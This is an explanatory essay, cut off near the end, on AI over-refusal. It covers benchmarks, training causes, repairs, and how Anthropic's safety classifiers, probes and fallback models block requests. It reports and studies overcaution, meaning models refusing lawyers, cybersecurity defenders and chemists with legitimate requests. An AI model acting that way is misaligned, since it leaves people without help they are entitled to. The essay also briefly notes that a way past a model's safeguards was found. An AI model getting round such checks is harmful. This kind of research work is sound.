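Refusals in training data usually begin with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether that sentence contributes to over-refusal. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 responses to harmful prompts, changing only how those responses were written. Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on responses with the stock sentence and the reasons, and 71% when trained on responses with the reasons alone.

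The wording of the apology mattered less than its regularity. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons instead, the model answered only 44%, a drop of 27 percentage points compared with 32 for the apology. A likely explanation is that a fixed opening makes the model choose between two kinds of response at the first word, that it can make this choice from crude cues in the prompt, and that the rest of the response follows from the choice.

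*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a related test on a base model, which had no safety training. When researchers started the model's answers with "I'm sorry", it refused both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as requests to stop a Python process. It refused more selectively when its answers started with "Okay".

Kim and Kim also tried to make the model over-refuse prompts containing a particular word. They made five versions of the training data, each with the stock sentence only in responses to prompts containing one keyword, about 51 of the 256. They tested each version on 50 harmless prompts per keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal" it fell from 64% to 52%, and for "kill" from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three prompts. The largest drop was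 for "money", from 60% to 36%, but answers to "money" prompts also fell to 42% in the other four versions, so only six of those 24 points seem specific to the word.

Trained refusals depend on more than the presence of particular words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which cybersecurity prompts models would refuse. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that used only the presence of attack-related words or claims of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, numerical summaries of the whole prompt, scored 0.827. They conclude that refusals depend on similarity in meaning to harmful content.

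The comparison was a little unfair, because an embedding also carries information about a prompt's words, and far more than two yes-or-no answers do. The comparison still rules out a short keyword list as the main explanation. Requests can resemble each other in ways other than sharing words.

### How researchers test for over-refusal

Ordinary prompts produce few refusals, so researchers build tests from harmless prompts that look harmful. The main ones differ in who wrote the prompts and who decided that they were harmless:

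| | XSTest (2023) | OR-Bench (2024) | XSB (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 250 | 80,000 | 340 |
| Unsafe prompts for comparison | 200 | 600 | 240 |
| Who wrote the harmless prompts | Researchers | An AI model | AI models, with corrections by researchers |
| Who judged them harmless | Researchers | Mostly a majority of three AI models | Researchers |
| How refusals were counted | By reading answers | By keywords, or by GPT-4 on a harder subset | By reading answers |

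XSTest has 25 harmless prompts of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, such as "coke", figures of speech, such as "killing time", and violence in video games. It also has unsafe prompts that differ from the harmless ones as little as possible, for example by asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. These identify models that score well on the harmless prompts simply by answering everything. Two of the researchers read each answer and recorded it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes answers where the model first objects and then helps anyway.

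Automatic scoring can make the same kind of mistake as the models. Röttger and colleagues tried a rule that counted any answer beginning with "I'm sorry" as a refusal. When GPT-4 answered a question about a dead hamster by first expressing sympathy and then giving advice, the rule counted the answer as a refusal.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing as well. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and hate. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but still provoke refusals. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. A prompt that failed the vote was still included if another unrestricted model answered it and the judges found the answer safe.

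*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces the third test, XSB, which extends XSTest to twelve types of prompt and marks the "Focus" words in each prompt that are likely to trigger a refusal. Researchers can then check whether a model refused because of those words. Yuan and colleagues analyzed refusals by Llama 3.1 8B with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to an output. The words SHAP identified matched the marked words with 82% accuracy. This supports the lexical overfitting explanation, at least for one small model on prompts designed to contain such words.

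A refusal rate on any of these tests is the share of deliberately difficult harmless prompts that a model refused. It is a poor measure of how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because almost none of their requests resemble the test prompts. A model could refuse 20% of the prompts in a test but far fewer than 1% of harmless requests in daily use.

### From the first scores to 2026

The early scores are out of date. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full OR-Bench set. By 2024, according to Cui and colleagues, newer models such as Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest.

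In Yuan and colleagues' 2025 results, refusal rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of XSB's harmless prompts and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL, a smaller model that also handles images, refused about 27% in the paper's results table, though the text gives 57.2%. Most refusals came from a few types of prompt, such as role play and questions about fictional characters' private details.

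Developers now report over-refusal in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In 2026 Anthropic said Claude Opus 5's rate of refusing benign requests was among the lowest of any recent model. In June it reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. On cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic also expects classifiers separate from the model to keep blocking some benign uses of Fable 5.1, in addition to the model's own refusals.

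In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) independently tested Qwen 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. It refused 21 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, or 2.1%. The study mainly examined how such rates change when users explain who they are.

### When explaining the context makes refusal more likely

Lawyers often can't send confidential case files to a commercial AI service, so they may run a small model on their own computer. Common advice for writing prompts is to state the user's role. Kucherenko and colleagues tested whether this advice backfires for lawyers. They gave four models 200 OR-Bench prompts from each of five categories, with and without an introduction. One introduction presented the user as a defence lawyer, and another as legal counsel for a national supreme court.

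In English, these introductions made Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model, refuse 2 to 20 times as often. The introduction mentioning the supreme court generally had a stronger effect than the one mentioning the lawyer. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after either legal introduction than after a crude attempt to switch off their restrictions. Qwen 3's refusal rate hardly changed.

The effect also depended on the language. Adding the supreme-court introduction made Apertus refuse about 16 times as many prompts in French but only about twice as many in German. Kucherenko and colleagues checked the German answers by hand and confirmed that the model had complied. The same model can evidently learn to refuse differently in different languages.

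They then used real documents, asking the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. These are the refusal rates without and with the supreme-court introduction:

| Model | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% → 69.0% | 25.6% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% |
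| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% |

On real judgments, the effect appeared in only two of the four models. Gemma refused more often on the artificial prompts but refused almost nothing on the real judgments. The study did not test an introduction that stated an ordinary occupation, such as teacher, so the increase in refusals might come from stating any role rather than from legal authority in particular. It also covered only small models, so its results are weak evidence about the large ones that companies run in data centres.

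Campbell and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% overall, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Requests about system hardening, which means making a computer harder to attack, had the highest refusal rate, at 43.8%.

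The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both attack-related words and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that this group had only about ten prompts, so it is weak evidence by itself.

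The students' prompts also differed in many ways besides these words, and people may be more likely to explain themselves when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the claims of authorisation and retried the same tasks, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims themselves contributed to the refusals. But the paper's wording suggests that they retried only the refused prompts. If so, chance may explain part of the drop, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

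One possible reason is that training may have linked claims of being a security researcher with misuse, because people who try to trick a model often make them. A model usually can't check who is typing, and if a claim of authority reliably produced an answer, anyone could make one. That is a good reason to ignore unverified claims, which would leave the refusal rate unchanged, but it doesn't justify refusing honest lawyers and defenders more often than people who say nothing about themselves.

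### Disagreement over what is harmless

The researchers who build these tests decide what a well-adjusted model should answer without consulting the developer's own rules. If a developer has deliberately chosen different rules, part of the measured refusal rate reflects that disagreement.

Some test prompts are more debatable than a request for help with a Python process. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, but the answer would help a shoplifter just as much. Yuan and colleagues also built a second test of 600 prompts, each meant to be harmless within a given scenario but often harmful outside it. In one scenario, a user who is learning German asks for a translation of a question about buying weapons on the dark web. The translation doesn't help the user buy them. In other scenarios, answering relies on the assumption that a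 fictional setting makes the information harmless.

Röttger and colleagues themselves defend some refusals of this kind. People can use fiction to extract harmful instructions, so a developer might reasonably want its model to refuse a question about staging a massacre for a television show, even though most people who ask would be honest. The researchers also suggest that OpenAI may have accepted refusals about fictional characters' private details, where GPT-4 failed most often, in order to protect real people's privacy.

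OR-Bench shows how the choice of judge can affect the result. Cui and colleagues considered using Claude 3 Opus to judge which prompts were harmless, but rejected it as too conservative because it agreed less with the other models. They then found that Claude models refused more of the supposedly harmless prompts than other families did. Some of those refusals were surely mistakes, but Claude models also lost points for applying a stricter standard of harm, which Cui and colleagues had excluded when they chose the judges.

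Harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless are a related problem. Measured against expert labels, the three judges wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed would be. That share is small, but many researchers use the harder subset of roughly 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models. Harmful prompts are more likely to meet that condition. If they were ten times as likely as harmless ones to meet it, they would make up about 16% of the subset, unless later checks removed them.

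The objection weakens the exact rates more than the general finding. When the prompt included an introduction that made the task no more dangerous, Llama 3.1 refused to extract information from about 830 more of the 1,652 court paragraphs in English than it did without one. Wherever one draws the line between harmless and harmful requests, a model that answers one version of a request and refuses another that is no more dangerous has made a mistake on one of them. Comparing versions of the same request therefore gives firmer evidence of error than a single score on prompts labelled harmless.

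### What repairs cost

Each explanation of over-refusal has led to a repair. Xue and colleagues added helpful answers to the cleaned versions of harmful training prompts, to teach the model to answer requests that share their harmless wording. Kim and Kim removed the stock sentence and kept the reasons. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training to push apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and their lookalikes. Yuan and colleagues left the model unchanged and either rephrased the prompt automatically or reduced the weight the model gave to the trigger words.

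| Repair | Model | Harmless lookalikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched harmless examples (Xue and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, unrestricted version | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Reasons without the stock sentence (Kim and Kim) | Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Separation before safety training (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Less weight on trigger words (Yuan and colleagues) | Llama 2 13B | 13.2% → 3.6% | 28.5% → 44.0% |
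| Automatic rephrasing (Yuan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% → 1.3% | 68.5% → 70.0% |

The results in each row come from different tests, so they don't show which repair is best. In every row, however, the model also answered more harmful requests after the repair. The size of that increase can depend on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, their repair raised the share of harmful requests answered from 8.2% to 25.3%.

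The table doesn't show that Llama 3's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 56% to 51% after Lu and colleagues' repair. Their smallest model, by contrast, became both safer and more helpful. Because they used XSTest's prompts in training, improvements on other tests, such as the OR-Bench result in the table, are better evidence that the repair worked.

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends partly on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests that look harmful, of which 1,000 really are, and that Lu and colleagues' rates for Llama 3 apply. The repaired model would answer 2,340 more harmless requests and 20 more harmful ones. Most developers would probably accept that if the 20 extra answers only helped people write insults, but they might not if even one helped somebody make a weapon.

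Researchers disagree about how much harm wrongful refusals do. Röttger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that exaggerated caution "does not obviously cause harm itself", and considered some of it reasonable for the sake of safety. Campbell and colleagues disagree, at least for cybersecurity. A defender whose network is under attack may not have time to rephrase a question, and an AI agent working alone may fail to complete the task. Meanwhile, attackers can choose models without such restrictions.

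Cui and colleagues found that, among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). This trade-off was strong among the models of 2024, but better training may weaken it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections on values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Their models, with up to three billion parameters, became harder to trick into harmful answers while avoiding over-refusal.

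## Separate classifiers on AI inputs and outputs: error rates in use

A developer who wants a model to refuse less usually has to retrain it. A separate safety classifier is easier to adjust because the developer can change its threshold without retraining anything. The developer can also count the classifier's blocks in real traffic, and Anthropic has published several such counts.

### A score for every token

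The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, are language models fine-tuned only for classification. The input classifier reads the whole prompt inside a template that asks whether the prompt is harmful, and its score is the probability it assigns to the reply "harmful".

Answers need a different method, because users watch them appear as the model writes. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful:

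score after n tokens = P(whole answer is harmful | first n tokens)

The system stops an answer the first time the classifier's score passes the threshold, even if the answer's average score is low. A single passage that the classifier mistakes for harmful can therefore stop a long, harmless answer, just as a single listed name can with a word-list filter.

Long answers also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If every token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 9.5% chance of being cut off. The true effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and so their scores aren't independent. For one of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in operation, so that a single stray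 score could not stop an answer.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones with high scores. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrong blocks, then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most misuse in their tests within those limits. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and by at most five points on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are designed to look harmful.

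Developers use such classifiers for a few severe risks, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each added subject would bring its own false positives, and a wrong block is easier to justify when a missed request could help someone cause mass deaths. Sharma and colleagues trained one pair of classifiers only on chemical weapons. The pair was not meant to stop someone from planning a bank robbery. The developer relies on the model's own training for that.

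### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic's first prototype, which Sharma and colleagues designed to be as hard as possible to get around, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They called this rate impractically high. An improved version, also aimed at the four kinds of weapons, refused about 1.74%.

Much of the improvement came from training the classifier on what to allow. Sharma and colleagues write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, from which a model generates training examples. They greatly expanded the part that lists harmless subjects, such as high-school chemistry and common medications. In early experiments, they also found harmless subjects that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the list and retrained it. They also adjusted the thresholds and made the examples more varied by rephrasing and translating them.

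The chemical-weapons classifiers started from a base model. Sharma and colleagues found that a model with ordinary safety training made a worse starting point, probably because it had already learned a different idea of harm and might, for example, treat every discussion of explosives as harmful. Over-refusal learned in training can therefore carry over to a filter built from such a model.

On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. That increase in refusals is only 19 conversations, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. The drop from the prototype's 44% to 1.74% is a fairer measure of the improvement, because the 0.38-point figure comes from rules that covered only one kind of weapon and isn't directly comparable with the 44%.

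Cunningham and colleagues then looked for a system that needed less computation. While a model writes, it computes internal numbers called activations. A probe, a simple formula applied to these numbers, can estimate whether the exchange is harmful with almost no extra computation. Their final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, then combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one only leads to a second check.

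They ran this system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms led to a flag. The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
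| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their newest design, compared with 0.38% in 2025. Most of this apparent fall must have come from changes other than the design, such as different rules, training data, thresholds or traffic. In their own table, the oldest design refused 0.073%, so the newest refused only about a third less, and the two designs in between had even lower rates. The newest design's main benefit was that it used less computing, and it also gave the best protection of the four in tests by paid attackers.

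These figures cover all refused traffic, including any harmful requests. Since harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic refused.

Other companies' filters are harder to compare. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage only checks whether the text is about biology. Google lets customers set the threshold on its main Gemini filters, so those filters have no single error rate.

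### When most blocks are wrong

Even with a very low false positive rate, most of a classifier's blocks will be wrong if harmful requests are rare enough, as with the GFW's search for proxies. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of those with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.1% of 999,900), so its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is just under 9%.

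The same calculation works for Anthropic's published rates, if one treats every refusal as a mistake and keeps the other assumptions:

| False positive rate | Wrong blocks | Right blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (prototype) | 439,956 | 95 | 0.02% |
| 1.74% (improved version) | 17,398 | 95 | 0.5% |
| 0.38% (chemical weapons only) | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% (the example) | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
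| 0.05% (probe and classifier) | 500 | 95 | 16% |

A developer may still reasonably run such a filter. With 1,000 wrong blocks for 95 right ones, it does more good than harm if stopping one harmful request prevents more harm than about 10.5 wrong blocks cause. That is doubtful for requests to write insults, but easy to believe for requests that could help somebody make a weapon, since most people who are wrongly blocked lose a few minutes.

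The same reasoning can justify a much broader filter. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 98 harmful requests instead of 95 but raise the false positive rate to 1%. The developer would stop three more harmful requests but wrongly block about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 3,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. If one of those three could lead to thousands of deaths, the lower threshold may still seem worthwhile.

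This argument depends on how much a block prevents. If a search engine would give the same information, blocking the answer achieves little. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies strict filters partly by tests suggesting that its Claude Fable 5 model could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Somebody who is blocked can also rephrase and try again, so a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests may stop fewer than 95% of the people who make them. But making a weapon takes many correct answers, so a filter that catches only some of the questions can still hinder someone trying to make one.

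A wrong block can waste a few minutes, but it may also delay medical research that would save lives, and the treatments that arrive late as a result are hard to count. A developer can reduce the harm from each mistake by giving the user something better than an error message, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system tells the user. The same happens when they detect distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

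That is a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and is counted if even one triggers a fallback. If a session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions would be affected. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects. Anthropic temporarily sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

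Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's description of further safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models. When these safeguards applied, the model became less effective, but users were not told or switched to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A user whose request was restricted by mistake would have no way to know this or report it.

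Users soon complained about the visible safeguards. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that simple tasks such as analysing code triggered them. The researchers it describes blamed keyword filters, but Anthropic says it uses trained classifiers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

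*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully test the model because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

The cybersecurity filter became stricter soon after the launch. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. Although this suggests the method was probably not dangerous, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method before the model returned on 1 July, and admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during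 ordinary coding and debugging.

### A deliberate margin of error

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Classifiers can't perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so also blocking harmless requests that closely resemble dangerous ones makes it less likely that a dangerous one gets through.

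In July Anthropic explained which cybersecurity requests it meant to block:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
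| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

A security consultant who tests clients' networks falls in the second row. The consultant's work is legal and useful, but the block is intended, so it isn't an error of scope. A programmer's debugging request that triggers the filter is a false positive by Anthropic's own rules. The low-risk row is less clear, because Anthropic would prefer to allow many of these requests but blocks them on purpose. It can foresee how many people this will affect without wanting to block any one of them, much as a censor can foresee the damage from blocking a shared address.

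### How Anthropic loosened the filters

In August Anthropic reported that a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now reach Fable 5 far more often. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

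The 85% figure also gives some idea of how imprecise the first filter was. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If so, nearly all the fallbacks that disappeared were for harmless requests. Even if every remaining fallback was justified, the original filter's precision in biology was about 15%.

Anthropic had expected many such mistakes. It argued that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter, including from people who never ask about biology. Under the broad filter, biologists could still use Opus, which was available anyway. This is a good defence of a temporary measure, but it weakens the longer the filter stays broad.

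Anthropic then updated its cybersecurity filter in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect the filter to intervene about 60% less often per session. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Where Anthropic had previously meant to block that work, allowing it narrowed the policy without making the classifier more accurate.

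The same announcement shows how the remaining errors affect performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's blog post, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If that explains the whole gap, the safeguards must have affected at least 5.1% of attempts, and probably more, because Opus 4.8 took over those tasks and would have completed some of them.

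Fable 5.2 followed in November. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). All these reductions are relative to an earlier version, so they don't give the share of harmless requests that Anthropic still blocks. One also can't multiply them together, since they may cover different subjects and kinds of use.

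### Errors that fall on experts

An average over all users says little about people whose work lies close to a forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless material:

| Material | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 1.50% |
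| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The first and third rows count only the refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. People who talked to a chatbot about chemistry were about nine times as likely as the average user to have an answer blocked by the classifiers. The rate for graduate-level questions was almost 70 times the average. These questions come from exams, not real requests, so the classifiers could block a working chemist more or less often than that.

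Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the knowledge to distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, which supports this explanation. Better classifiers should help, but some advanced requests are ambiguous even to an expert. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and a more knowledgeable classifier still could not determine their purpose.

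Most of a classifier's mistakes can fall on a small group of requests while its average error rate stays low. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are advanced chemistry questions, and the classifier blocks 26% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is only 0.36%, but more than 70% of the wrong blocks fall on the chemistry questions.

The newer system may also flag harmless requests from scientists more often than its average suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. They report no rate for scientists using the complete system, so that rate could be much higher than the 0.05% average. Fable 5's first biology filter was even more uneven, since biologists encountered it in nearly all their work and most users never did.

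### Checking the person instead of the text

A consultant and a criminal may type the same request for help breaking into a network. The difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, which can't be verified from the request alone. A company can check this outside the conversation, before it gives someone access.

Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It also planned to let a few biology researchers use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. By September, it had two application schemes. The Cyber Verification Program gave security workers looser safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos later. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first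 participants for Mythos 5.1.

Vetting users changes the base rate of harmful requests. If only one request in a million from approved users were harmful, instead of 100, the classifier in the earlier example would still wrongly block about 1,000 harmless requests per million, but would usually catch at most one harmful request. Its precision would be about 0.1%. Removing the filter for these users would prevent many wrongful blocks and let through very little harm, provided that the vetting worked and nobody stole an approved account.

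People outside the schemes are still subject to the broad filter. Students, independent researchers and small companies may find it harder than large laboratories to prove a legitimate purpose, and nationality can also affect access. In September only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had recently expanded both programmes.

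## Does the comparison hold? The argument and the differences

The case for comparing the GFW with AI filters comes down to a short argument:

1. The GFW decides what to block by testing a stand-in for what it wants to stop.
2. AI filters also decide by testing a stand-in.
3. A stand-in that fits its target imperfectly catches other things.
4. So AI filtering will be over-broad in the way the GFW is.

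### Testing the premises

The GFW certainly works by stand-ins, but some match their targets much better than others. If the censor wants to block a whole site, the site's domain name is almost the same thing as the target. The operators have repaired their worst domain rules, so most domain rules now probably block few unrelated sites. An IP address shared by a thousand sites is a very poor match for any one of them. The premise is true, but we can't tell from it how much any particular rule will overblock.

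Whether an AI filter uses a stand-in depends on what the developer wants to stop. Some rules concern the text itself. If a developer doesn't want its model to write racial slurs, a filter that reads the answer checks directly for what the developer objects to. It may still misjudge a quotation, but that error comes from misreading the text, not from using a stand-in. Other rules aim to prevent harm, and for these the text is only evidence of what somebody might do later. Filters for weapons and hacking enforce rules of this second kind, so the premise holds for them.

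An imperfect stand-in can miss targets without catching anything else. A rule that matches only the exact name torproject.org affects no other site, but it lets www.torproject.org through, so all its errors are underblocking. Operators choose between the two kinds of error when they write a rule or set a threshold. The argument therefore holds only if the operator would rather hit some bystanders than miss some targets. Anthropic made that choice for Fable 5's first biology filter because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. The evidence about the GFW is mixed. Its operators accepted all the damage from blocking encrypted SNI, but they applied their rule against random-looking traffic to only a small part of the internet.

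With that premise added, the argument shows that AI filters will block some harmless material, and tests and company reports confirm that they do. It does not show that they over-block as much as the GFW does, or for the same reason, though "in the way the GFW is" could also mean either of these.

The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because researchers count the GFW's errors in sites or connections and AI errors in requests or sessions. Blocking an address can make a site unreachable across a whole country for years, while a refusal denies one person an answer, so wrongly blocking 2% of sites does a very different amount of harm from wrongly refusing 2% of requests. Error rates also depend heavily on how the operator builds and tunes the filter. Anthropic's first prototype refused 44% of traffic and its later system 0.05%, though both used trained classifiers.

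### What each filter can see

The main objection to the comparison is that the two kinds of overblocking have different causes. Blocking an IP address cuts off every site that shares it, whatever those sites contain. Cloudflare compares this to stopping all mail to a skyscraper, which affects every tenant. An AI filter analyses the text it judges, so when it blocks a harmless question, it has misclassified that question.

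The objection depends on distinguishing errors a filter makes because it lacks information from errors it makes because it uses information badly. Suppose an address hosts 1,000 sites and the censor objects to one. A filter that has only the address must either block all 1,000, 999 of them wrongly, or let the forbidden site through. Better equipment cannot change this unless it gives the filter more information, such as the site's name.

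A classifier that blocks a schoolchild's question about cells usually has enough information to allow it. Better training can correct this error. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

But some AI errors have the same cause as the GFW's. When a security consultant and a criminal type the same request, a filter that has only the text must block both or neither, as the GFW must when it has only an IP address that two sites share. Anthropic's schemes for verifying users add information about who is asking, much as the SNI field lets the GFW identify which site on a shared server a user wants.

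Nobody has measured how many AI errors are of this kind. Better rules and training produced the 85% reduction, which suggests that most of the mistakes made by Fable 5's first biology filter were of a different kind. Errors of this kind are probably a larger share in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help.

The objection also helps explain who gets hurt. Sites that share an IP address may have nothing in common except a hosting company, so blocking the address can also block sites on unrelated subjects. AI filtering errors mostly affect people whose work resembles something forbidden, such as chemists and network defenders.

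### AI measures that work like address blocks

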